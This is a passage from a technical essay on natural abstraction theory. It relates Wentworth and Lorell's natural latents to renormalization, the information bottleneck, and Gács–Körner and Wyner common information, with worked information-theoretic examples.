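| 1.6 to 2.8 | Follow the majority, and let one chosen spin break ties |
| 1 to 1.6 | Follow the majority, and break ties in a direction fixed in advance |
| 0.95 to 1 | Follow the majority, and break ties in the direction of the overall magnetisation |
| Below 0.95 | Follow the overall magnetisation unless all four spins oppose it |

Majority rule with random tie-breaking was far from the best. The best way to compress four spins into one changes with temperature, even though the lattice and its interactions are the same in every row. This complicates the idea that a system has one natural summary. A larger summary might remove some of this dependence, since four bits could record all four spins.

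Later work in this line uses better estimates of mutual information. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies neural-network estimates to the symmetries and phases of physical systems.

### Relevance as compression

Koch-Janusz and Ringel described their algorithm as a variant of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. The bottleneck compresses data X into a summary T that still predicts a target Y. It chooses T to minimise

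I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y),

where β sets how many bits of storage a bit of prediction is worth. When β is very large, the result approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. Smaller values allow the summary to drop information that costs too much to keep.

In the earlier example of three dials, the minimal sufficient statistic is the number of dials reading "fast". It has an entropy of 1.84 bits and provides 0.862 bits of information about the gear. A majority vote has an entropy of 1 bit and provides 0.816 bits, which makes it the better summary unless β exceeds about 18. The exact theorems about abstraction require the full count, but an organism or machine with limited memory would probably use the vote.

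In Koch-Janusz and Ringel's version, X is the block, Y is the distant surroundings, and the number of hidden units limits the size of the summary. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) examined how relevance in the bottleneck relates to relevance in renormalization in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*. Standard results about critical points suggest why the two should agree. At the critical temperature of the two-dimensional magnet, correlations in local magnetisation fall with distance r as r^(−1/4), while correlations in local energy fall as r^(−2). When correlations are weak, mutual information is proportional to their square. Moving 100 times farther away therefore reduces the information carried by the magnetisation by a factor of about 10, and that carried by the energy by a factor of about 100 million. A summary with room for only one quantity should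 keep the magnetisation, which is also the quantity that responds to an external field, the most relevant kind of departure from the critical point.

These exponents also bear on the claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, because they help to separate basic quantities from blends of them. The telephone theorem and the resampling results cannot do this. Near a fixed point, each basic quantity grows or shrinks by its own constant factor at every step, but a sum of two quantities with different factors does not, so the flow distinguishes the basic quantities from such sums. A product of the two still changes by a constant factor, and ruling it out requires the further condition that a quantity be smooth at the fixed point, with a nonzero slope there. This partly solves the problem of blends, but only for systems near a fixed point, and it is not obvious that a gear is such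 a system.

### Summaries that predict themselves

A summary can carry information about distant parts of a system without being enough to predict what happens next. A pendulum's position, for example, is informative about its surroundings but doesn't determine which way the pendulum is moving. Position and velocity together are enough to predict the pendulum's later positions and velocities.

Physicists look for sets of variables with this property when they describe fluids, metals and other large systems. The usual candidates are hydrodynamic variables, such as the local densities of mass, momentum and energy. These quantities are conserved, so they can change in one place only by flowing to or from another, which takes a long time over large distances. Almost everything else about the molecules settles into a random-looking state much sooner. The hydrodynamic variables therefore follow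 a closed set of equations, in which their future depends only on their present values and perhaps some added noise.

Heat in a metal bar is the simplest case. The temperature T along the bar obeys ∂T/∂t = D·∂²T/∂x², where D measures how quickly heat spreads. The equation doesn't refer to individual atoms. A wavelike variation of wavelength λ fades over a time of λ²/(4π²D), so broad variations in temperature outlast fine ones. In iron, where D is about 0.23 cm² per second, this time is 11 seconds for a wavelength of 10 cm and 0.11 seconds for 1 cm.

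The telephone theorem gives a different result for the same bar. If the bar is isolated and noise erases its details over time, as in the gas example, only the total energy survives in the limit. The temperature variations have disappeared by then, although someone holding one end of a heated bar needs to know about them. Everyday abstractions resemble these variations more than the total energy. For example, a cat's position and direction are not conserved, but they predict where the cat will be a moment later.

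Natural abstraction theory does not guarantee that its summaries have closure, a gap already raised in a comment on the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Closure is also a stricter test than survival at a distance, because a researcher can check a proposed summary by running its equations forward and comparing the results with the system's behavior.

### From physical systems to minds

Renormalization and natural abstraction theory share the principle of keeping the information that matters far away from its source. Koch-Janusz and Ringel turned that principle into a working algorithm for finite systems three years before Wentworth began his project. But neither theory contains the other. Renormalization describes how laws change with scale, including the exponents that experiments can measure, and it has a long record of correct predictions. Natural abstraction theory has no comparable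 numbers, but it addresses a question that renormalization leaves out, whether separate agents will represent the world with the same latents.

Very different substances can behave alike at large scales, which physicists call universality. This gives some reason to think that very different learners may think alike too. If only a few quantities affect the large-scale behaviour of a magnet, any observer who predicts that behaviour well must use information about those quantities, however the observer works. On AXRP, Wentworth made a related argument about goals, saying that an agent can affect distant things only through the influences that reach them, so agents that want to affect such things have reason to care about the same surviving information.

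Both arguments depend on what the agents predict or want, and they work for agents concerned with the same distant part of the world at the same scale. In the Ising chain with K = 1, the concept of alignment would be useful to an observer who deals with adjacent spins but almost useless to one who sees only every sixteenth spin, though both would be right about the chain.

The dimer experiment also suggests that a system's structure alone does not determine what a learner extracts from it. But the experiment used very small networks by current standards, so it is weak evidence about how often large ones diverge.

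The physical argument for universality also relies on a space of possible laws, a coarse-graining step that acts on them, and a fixed point to which many of them flow. A version for minds would need a space of possible learners and a process, such as training or evolution, that makes them more alike. The flow of a magnet's couplings doesn't provide this process, because it acts on the magnet and leaves the observer unchanged.

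Agents that keep the same information may still store it differently. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their network four hidden units for a block of four spins, each unit tracked one spin, but one unit pointed down whenever its spin pointed up. This reversal doesn't change the mutual information. In the interview, Wentworth described a more extreme case in which an agent encrypts everything it perceives and decrypts it only before acting. Such an agent could behave optimally while its internal states looked like noise. He expects selection to favour simpler representations because they tend to keep working when the data or the agent's parameters change slightly. This is a hypothesis about how learners develop, and universality among magnets and fluids is not evidence for it.

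## Are natural latents a new object or a combination of two old ones?

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions and still explain them differently, because theories with different unobserved parts can fit the same observations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which part of one agent's explanation must be recoverable from the other's. They have in mind humans and AI systems, but also scientists who hope their concepts will carry over into a later theory.

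Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two patches of metal or two parts of a photograph. They give the same probability to every pair of values and agree on where X₁ ends and X₂ begins. Each model has its own latent, which accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

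Suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin to choose between a red deck, with cards numbered 1 to 8, and a blue deck, with cards numbered 1 to 4. The dealer draws a card, X₁, puts it back, shuffles, and draws a card, X₂, from the same deck. The colour of the deck satisfies mediation, because once you know the colour, seeing one card doesn't help you predict the other. It also satisfies redundancy, because you can tell the colour from either card alone, so it is a natural latent. The number on X₁ is not redundant, because you can't determine it from X₂.

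### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent R. A latent R is redundant if R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In the exact case, the proof takes one line. Suppose Λ has the value λ. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, so for any value r,

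P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)².

A number equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1. Once λ is known, R is therefore certain. The same argument in bits is

H(R|Λ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) = 0,

where the inequality is the data processing inequality. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead, which lets them keep track of errors when the conditions hold only approximately.

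A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other, which makes them the same variable up to relabeling.

Wentworth and Lorell take the first two properties as hints that different minds will converge. A system that predicts X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel would benefit from passing on the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input would benefit from tracking information present in every input. These arguments are informal, and they concern what would be useful rather than what any learning process will produce.

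### When can Alice be sure?

By the translatability theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" direction follows from the minimality property, since Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption and so determines Alice's latent if hers is natural. The argument needs no joint model of the two latents. If Alice's latent equals f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) with certainty in her model, these functions also agree with certainty in Bob's, because the two models make the same predictions. The one-line proof then works inside Bob's model.

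The other direction follows because the theorem holds for any mediator Bob uses. X₁ is a mediator, since once X₁ is known, it is trivially independent of X₂. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

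In the card example, Alice might use a latent that records both the colour and whether the number on X₁ is even. This is still a mediator, but if Bob's latent were X₂, he could not recover whether the number was even. If Alice knew that Bob's latent always included all of X₁, she would know that he could recover hers. The guarantee requires a natural latent only because it must hold for every possible Bob, including one whose latent is just a copy of half the data.

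The guarantee is also limited. Anyone who can see a card can read its colour, whatever their model of the dealer. The theorem adds that Bob's latent is enough to determine the colour, even after the cards are put away. It does not imply that Bob represents colour separately, or that Alice's latent is easy to compute from his. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

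Much also depends on how the agents divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose four lamps stand in a row. A fair coin decides whether the first two are both on or both off, and a separate coin does the same for the last two.

| Lamps in X₁ | Lamps in X₂ | Natural latent | Size (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Both coins | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | The second coin | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | A constant | 0 |

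All three rows describe the same lamps with the same probabilities. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on one row, but it doesn't provide a way to choose it.

### What two observers can both compute

Information theorists studied redundancy and mediation separately in the 1970s. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner considered two observers, one who sees only X₁ and one who sees only X₂. The observers must write down the same answer without communicating, and the answer should contain as much information as possible.

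In the original problem, each observer sees a long series of independent draws, and their answers need only agree with a probability that approaches 1. Gács and Körner proved that the most the observers can agree on, per draw, is still the entropy of the largest variable that each can compute with certainty from a single draw, even though long series allow averaging. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) point out in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* that this formula, which many later papers treat as the definition, is a non-trivial result.

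The largest such variable can be found by drawing a graph with a dot for every value of X₁ and every value of X₂. A line connects two dots if the pair can occur together. The observers' answers must match on every possible pair, so the answer must be the same throughout each connected component, meaning each set of dots joined by some path of lines. Both observers can compute the component's label, so this label is the largest such variable. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of this label.

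In the card example, lines connect every red card to every red card and every blue card to every blue card, but no line connects red to blue. The graph has two components, each with probability 1/2, so the common information is 1 bit.

This variable always exists, even if it is only a constant. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) gives its main properties: every other variable that both observers can compute is a function of it, and it is unique up to relabelling. These properties closely resemble the maximality and uniqueness of natural latents.

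Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, found that at least four early works had independently arrived at the same construction. One is a little-known note by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon treated variables that determine each other as the same piece of information, and ranked one piece above another if it determines the other. The common part of X₁ and X₂ is then the highest piece that ranks below both. Banerjee and Griffith call the lower of two pieces in this ranking an "abstraction" of the higher.

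In another of the four works, the economist Robert Aumann used the construction to define common knowledge. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Banerjee and Griffith give an example with four possible states of the world. One observer cannot tell state 1 from state 4, and the other cannot tell state 1 from state 2. If the true state is 2, both know that it is either 1 or 2. That is not common knowledge, because the second observer cannot rule out state 1, in which the first observer would think state 4 possible. Whether the state is 3 is the only thing that is always common knowledge.

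Exact redundancy is an equally strict condition, because the value of a redundant latent is then always common knowledge between someone who sees only X₁ and someone who sees only X₂.

### The least that explains a dependence

In 1975, Aaron Wyner approached common information from the side of mediation. Wyner common information is the least information about the pair that any mediator W can carry:

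C = min I(X₁,X₂;W), over all W that make X₁ and X₂ independent.

The two measures lie on either side of mutual information:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner.

Both halves follow from the data processing inequality. If Q is the common part, then Q is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, so H(Q) = I(Q;Q) ≤ I(X₁;X₂). If W is a mediator, then X₁ → W → X₂ is a Markov chain, so I(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;W) ≤ I(X₁,X₂;W). The gaps can be large, and Gács and Körner titled their paper *Common information is far less than mutual information*.

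Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is flipped with probability 0.1. All four pairs of values are possible, so the graph has a single component, and the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Wyner's best mediator for this pair is a hidden fair bit W, of which X₁ and X₂ are separate noisy copies. Each copy has an error rate a, and the copies differ when exactly one is wrong, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.1 and a ≈ 0.053. The pair has 1.469 bits of entropy, and each copy has only 0.298 bits left once W is known, so W carries 1.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits about the pair. Wyner proved that no mediator can carry less, so explaining the dependence between X₁ and X₂ takes more information than they share.

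| Latent | Makes X₁ and X₂ independent? | Can be worked out from X₁? | Can be worked out from X₂? | Information about the pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Wyner's W | Yes | No | No | 0.873 |
| X₁ | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| X₂ | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

A natural latent would need "yes" in all three middle columns. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran observe that for any two of the three conditions, some latent always satisfies both, so one has to consider all three together to see that a pair has no natural latent.

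In the earlier example of a gear with two dials, W is the gear's speed and a = 0.1. The dials share 0.320 bits of information, and Wyner's quantity is 0.742 bits. The true speed is thus a simplest possible explanation of why the dials agree, but it is not an exact natural latent, because neither dial determines it with certainty.

A communication problem studied by Robert Gray and Wyner shows why the two measures differ. A sender transmits X₁ to one receiver and X₂ to another, using one shared message and two private ones. Wyner's measure is the size of the smallest shared message that keeps the total transmission as short as possible. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) reports that Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner described Gács–Körner common information in the same setting, as the size of the largest shared message for which neither receiver receives more information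 than it needs.

For the cards, a single shared message achieves both aims. The sender announces the colour to both receivers, which takes 1 bit, and sends each receiver its card's number, which takes 2.5 bits on average. The total is 6 bits, the entropy of the pair, and each receiver receives 3.5 bits, the entropy of one card. No shared message achieves both aims for the noisy bit. Keeping the total at 1.469 bits over a long series requires a shared message of at least 0.873 bits per draw. With Wyner's W, each receiver receives 1.171 bits to learn a single bit. Without a shared message, each receives 1 bit, but the total rises to 2 bits.

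### When does an exact natural latent exist?

Two variables have an exact natural latent only when their Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner common information are equal. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent. It is a mediator and a function of the pair, so it carries H(Λ) bits about them, and the Wyner common information is at most H(Λ). Λ can also be computed from either variable alone, so H(Λ) is at most the Gács–Körner common information. But the Gács–Körner common information never exceeds the mutual information, which never exceeds the Wyner common information, so all three must equal H(Λ).

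The converse also holds. The mutual information splits into two parts,

I(X₁;X₂) = H(Q) + I(X₁;X₂ | Q),

where Q is again the common part. If H(Q) already equals the mutual information, no dependence remains once Q is known. Q is then a mediator as well as redundant, so it is a natural latent.

It is less obvious that the other half of the inequality is enough by itself. For any mediator W,

I(X₁,X₂;W) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₂;W | X₁) + I(X₁;W | X₂).

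If Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information, the last two terms must be zero for the best W, so someone who has seen X₁ would learn nothing more about W from X₂, and vice versa. Information theorists call this the double Markov condition. It is weaker than redundancy because W need not be a function of X₁ or of X₂. In the card example, the colour together with the result of an unrelated coin toss satisfies this condition, although no card shows how the coin landed.

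The graph of possible pairs joins x₁ and x₂ when the two values can occur together. An observer who sees x₁ and an observer who sees x₂ must then give the same probabilities for W, since each would give those probabilities after seeing both. The probabilities for W are therefore the same throughout each connected component of the graph. Once the component's label is known, W gives no further information about the pair, so if W is a mediator, the label is one too. A latent that is natural in the weaker sense is thus the common part with some irrelevant randomness attached.

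This result is the double Markov property from Csiszár and Körner's textbook, which Wentworth rediscovered while working toward the telephone theorem. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove the property using the graph.

The existence condition dates from 1974. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, list four equivalent statements and credit them to Ahlswede and Körner.

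1. Wyner common information equals mutual information.
2. Gács–Körner common information equals mutual information.
3. Some variable is a mediator and satisfies the double Markov condition.
4. X₁ and X₂ are independent given their common part.

Wentworth and Lorell characterise exact natural latents in almost the same words as the fourth statement. They call f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) a deterministic constraint, and find that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the variables are independent given the value of such a constraint.

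Even the definition has a close predecessor. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran write that Q "perfectly resolves" X₁ and X₂ if I(X₁;X₂ | Q) = 0 and H(Q|X₁) = H(Q|X₂) = 0. The first equation is the mediation condition, and the other two are the redundancy condition. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) used the same definition in research on complex systems. For two variables, an exact natural latent is therefore an old object, the variable that Gács and Körner identified, in the special case where it also meets Wyner's requirement.

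### A test for any pair

The older literature supplies a practical test for whether a natural latent exists. Wang and colleagues simplify each of two variables by merging values that lead to the same predictions about the other, which gives a minimal sufficient statistic. A natural latent exists if and only if one of these statistics determines the other.

Every red card leads to the same prediction about the other card, and the blue cards likewise share a prediction of their own. Both variables simplify to the colour, so the pair passes. The noisy bit fails because neither X₁ nor X₂ can be simplified, and X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

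Now suppose the dealer does not put the first card back. The graph still has one red and one blue component, so both observers can agree on the colour, and the Gács–Körner common information is still 1 bit. But someone who holds the red 3 knows that the other card is not the red 3. Each card leads to a different prediction, so no cards can be merged, and the pair fails the test. The mutual information rises to 1.304 bits, and the colour accounts for only 1 bit of it. There is no exact natural latent, even though there is no noise and the colour is visible on both cards.

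*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) shows that simplifying the variables in this way leaves both common-information measures unchanged. This suits a theory of abstraction because one can ignore the jitter of atoms in one patch of a gear from the start, without affecting any shared latent, if it gives no information about another patch.

The result matters to Wang and colleagues because of a problem in cryptography. Two parties want to produce random outputs X₁ and X₂ with a chosen joint distribution, and neither may learn more about the other's output than its own output reveals. They can toss private coins and send each other messages. This is easy for the cards. One party tosses a coin and announces a colour, and each then privately picks a number.

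This is impossible for the noisy bit. Given the record of the parties' messages, their outputs are independent, because only private coin tosses remain. Privacy also requires that neither party can learn anything new about the other's output from the record. These are the conditions in the third statement, so the record would have to be a natural latent in the weaker sense, and the noisy bit has none. Cryptographers call distributions that have such a latent trivial. With a supply of data from any nontrivial distribution, two parties who follow the rules can compute any function securely.

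Nearly all distributions are non-trivial in this sense. If a model gives every pair of values a positive probability, the graph has one component, and the common part is a constant. An exact natural latent then exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent, in which case there is no dependence to explain. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases, such as the temperature of a gas, are usually approximate.

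### Resampling keeps the Gács–Körner part

The same graph shows how natural latents relate to Wentworth's earlier definition of abstraction by resampling. Each possible pair (x₁, x₂) is a line in the graph. Redrawing one variable while the other stays fixed can only move the sampler to another line that meets the fixed variable's dot. Repeated redraws can therefore reach every line in the starting component but never leave it.

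The components are the groups of states whose labels resampling preserves, so

RedInfo = Gács–Körner common information.

*The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* comes close to this result when it describes the common part through an "ergodic decomposition", the usual term for splitting a random process into parts that never mix.

Wentworth's minimal latents of 2022 required the variables to be independent given whatever resampling conserves. This is the fourth of Ahlswede and Körner's statements, so for two variables with finitely many values, minimal latents exist under the same condition as natural latents.

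With three or more variables, the definitions are no longer equivalent. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and places a third so that the number of heads is even. Any two coins determine the remaining one, so resampling one coin at a time changes nothing and conserves all 2 bits. But any two coins are independent, so the three have no common part. They have no natural latent either, because only a constant is redundant, and the coins are not independent given a constant.

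Information theorists have also extended the older definitions to more than two variables. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's quantity and reports an extension of Gács and Körner's by Himanshu Tyagi, Prakash Narayan and Piyush Gupta. If several variables have an exact natural latent, it still determines the common part of them all, by maximality, and the common part determines it. The two are therefore the same, so the common part is the only candidate to check when looking for an exact natural latent.

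### Does the translation theorem have a precedent?

By the standards used for the earlier theorems, the existence condition is a restatement. Wentworth and Lorell offer it as a source of intuition, not as a main result. The theorem that a mediator determines any redundant variable is a corollary of the data processing inequality, and minimality, maximality and uniqueness are corollaries of that theorem.

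It is harder to say whether the if-and-only-if statement about Alice and Bob is new, but its ingredients are old. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use the fact that X₁ and X₂ are themselves mediators, which forces Alice's latent to be redundant. The proof is short in Shannon's ranking. A latent that every mediator determines must rank below both X₁ and X₂, so it must be a function of their common part. If it is also a mediator, then so is the common part, and the pair has a natural latent.

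Statisticians similarly define a minimal sufficient statistic as a sufficient statistic that every other sufficient statistic determines. For finite data, one always exists because the common part of two sufficient statistics is still sufficient. The common part of two mediators, however, need not be a mediator. For the noisy bit, X₁ and X₂ are both mediators, but their common part is a constant, which explains none of the dependence between them. The translatability theorem identifies when this failure does not occur.

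The closest precedent is Wentworth's own 2022 argument about minimal latents, which already used all the variables except one as a latent. With two variables, that is the step in which Bob chooses X₁ or X₂. In the exact case, the 2025 paper mainly adds the second agent.

None of these older works states the theorem as a condition for translating between two models. They deal with how much information two parties who see different data can extract, transmit or hide. In the theorem, Alice and Bob model the same data and differ only in the latent variables they use to explain it. The absence of this version from the older works is weak evidence that it is new, since a result with so short a proof could easily appear as a textbook exercise under another name. On the evidence so far, the theorem is a corollary whose interpretation seems to be new.

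A reader of the September 2025 paper would have trouble reaching this judgment from its five references: Quine's essay, Judea Pearl's textbook on causality, a study of interpretable features in language models, a blog post on merging models, and a paper on neural networks that converge on similar representations. None of them concerns common information, so they don't direct readers to the older papers that fully explain when exact natural latents exist for two variables and give a simple test for finding them.

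## What survives when the natural latent conditions hold only approximately?

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ 99% of the time and a fresh coin toss the other 1%. The toss matches X₁ half the time, so the two bits differ with probability 0.005.

| How often a toss replaces the copy | Gács–Körner common information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal correlation |
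|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.90 |

Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. Hans Witsenhausen used it in 1975 to explain the collapse in the second column. If observers of X₁ and X₂ can both compute the same non-constant variable with certainty, their computations have a correlation of exactly 1, so a maximal correlation of 0.99 rules out any such variable. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation is |ρ|. Their Gács–Körner common information is therefore zero whenever |ρ| is below 1, while their Wyner common information stays positive. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) uses this contrast to separate the two families of definitions.

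Witsenhausen also showed that a long series of independent pairs has the same maximal correlation as a single pair. So if two observers each see a million draws of the 1% pair and each must announce a fair bit, they will disagree at least 0.5% of the time. They can achieve that minimum by each announcing the first bit they saw.

When two people each flip the same coin n times, their results are repeated readings of one shared cause, the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the maximal correlation between their results is n/(n + 2). This is 0.998 for 1,000 flips each and approaches 1 as n grows, but never reaches it. Gears and gases resemble the coin in this respect, so a theory of their abstractions has to allow for small errors.

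### An accounting system for errors

Wentworth and Lorell measure every error in bits. A condition such as mediation amounts to a claim that the joint distribution factorises in a certain way, and its error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorised one. For mediation between two variables, this is

D(P(Λ,X₁,X₂) ‖ P(Λ)·P(X₁|Λ)·P(X₂|Λ)) = I(X₁;X₂ | Λ),

the dependence that the latent leaves unexplained. For redundancy, they use the same device in an unusual way. They write down the claim that Xⱼ makes the latent independent of an identical copy of itself, which can only be true if Xⱼ determines the latent. The KL divergence for this claim works out to H(Λ|Xⱼ), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing Xⱼ.

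KL divergence is useful because it splits into one non-negative term for each variable, so errors add. Suppose two network diagrams both approximately describe the same variables, and a single ordering of the variables is compatible with the arrows in both. A third diagram that takes each variable's incoming arrows from either of the first two then has an error of at most the sum of theirs. Wentworth and Lorell call this the Frankenstein rule. Using this and a few similar rules, they can write out the proof of an exact theorem and total the errors at the end.

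For their main theorem, that a mediator Λ determines any redundant latent R, the total is

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is Λ's mediation error and ε_red is the larger of R's two redundancy errors. With two observables, the bound also follows from standard inequalities without any diagrams:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(R;X₁ | Λ) + H(R|X₁),

I(R;X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(R|X₂).

The first line splits the uncertainty about R into the part that knowing X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second holds because R cannot contain more information about X₁ than R and X₂ do together, and once X₂ is known, R can add at most H(R|X₂) bits. Setting the errors to zero gives the exact theorem, so this result extends it, though it is still a short deduction from textbook facts.

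In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two runs. The first run's median is nearly redundant because the second run almost always has the same median, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

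The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because the first run determines its own median with certainty. Counting the two redundancy errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits, and a normal approximation gives a true value of about 0.041 bits.

When a latent takes discrete values, low conditional entropy does mean that one can guess it correctly with high probability, although Wentworth warned in an earlier post that it might not. By a standard inequality, the best guess's probability of error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so 0.058 bits means an error rate of at most 2.9%. Carol's two medians actually disagree about 1.8% of the time.

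The guarantee for Alice and Bob still holds approximately. If Alice's latent has redundancy errors of at most ε and Bob's latent is an exact mediator, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 2ε. Conversely, if every exact mediator determines Alice's latent to within δ, then X₁ and X₂ each do so, because each is itself an exact mediator. Her redundancy errors are therefore at most δ.

The bounds get worse as the number of observables increases. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell advise treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the rest as another.

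### How the errors trade off

A natural latent needs a small mediation error and small redundancy errors at the same time. An identity called the sum rule limits how small these errors can be together.

For redundancy, the rule uses the weaker double Markov condition, which allows a latent to contain irrelevant randomness. The error is then I(Λ;X₂ | X₁), the information about the latent that X₂ adds once X₁ is known, instead of H(Λ|X₁).

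The derivation applies the chain rule for mutual information twice. First, the information that both observables give about the latent is the amount from X₂ plus whatever X₁ adds:

I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₂).

Second, the information that Λ and X₁ together give about X₂ can be counted in either order:

I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | Λ).

Solving the second equation for I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) and adding the first cancels I(Λ;X₂), which leaves

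I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. The sum rule follows from the chain rule and holds for any latent and any distribution with finite information. All redundancy error comes either from information in the latent beyond what the observables share, or from shared information that the latent fails to explain. When the last term is zero, the rule reduces to the identity for exact mediators in the discussion of Wyner common information.

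If the mediation error must be zero, the smallest possible sum of the redundancy errors is the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. When a coin toss replaces the bit 1% of the time, this is 0.995 − 0.955 = 0.040 bits, or 0.020 for each observable. There is no longer an exact common part, but a very good approximate natural latent remains. When the bit flips 10% of the time, the sum is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, nearly two-thirds of the information the two bits share.

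Few other cases are this easy. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can find this minimum for every distribution unless P equals NP. Normal distributions are an important exception.

### Half a bit that never goes away

For two normal variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²) and the Wyner common information is ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The difference between them simplifies to log(1 + ρ). Dividing it equally, a latent that explains all of the dependence has a redundancy error of at least

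½ log(1 + ρ)

for one of the two observables. As the correlation approaches 1, this rises to half a bit. At a correlation of exactly 1 it falls to zero, because the observables are then identical and either one can serve as the latent.

Allowing some mediation error reduces the cost. Let m be the number of bits of dependence that the latent may leave unexplained, and let s be the correlation that corresponds to m bits, so that s = √(1 − 2^(−2m)). The smallest achievable redundancy error for each observable is then

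½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 + s)).

A simple latent reaches this value. Each observable is a multiple of a shared normal variable Λ plus private noise, and the two noise terms have correlation s, so exactly m bits of dependence remain once Λ is known. Proving that no other latent does better is harder. By the sum rule, minimising the redundancy errors for a given m is the same as minimising I(Λ;X₁,X₂), the information the latent carries about the observables. This is Wyner's problem with the independence requirement relaxed. Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had already solved it for normal variables, and their solution covers every latent, including those that are not normal, so the formula gives the minimum over all latents rather than just the value for this one family.

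For ρ = 0.9, the observables share 1.198 bits, and the trade-off looks like this.

| Dependence left unexplained (bits) | Smallest redundancy error for each observable (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

Allowing the first 0.01 bits of error in the explanation removes 0.08 bits of redundancy error from each side, so requiring a perfect explanation substantially increases the redundancy errors. In the fourth row all three errors are equal, and no latent can bring all of them below 0.183 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, this balanced error rises to ½ log(4/3), or about 0.208 bits.

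As the observables become more alike, the errors shrink relative to the information they share, because the errors have a ceiling while the shared information grows without limit. At a correlation of 0.9, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator is 39% of the shared information. At 0.999, the observables share 4.48 bits, and the error of 0.4996 bits is only 11% of that. The half bit comes from the small differences that remain between the observables, much as two people who measure the same length very accurately still disagree about the last digit.

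### Is the bias of a coin a natural latent?

Wentworth and Lorell use the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent, because the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give approximately the same estimate of it. The sum rule seems to contradict them.

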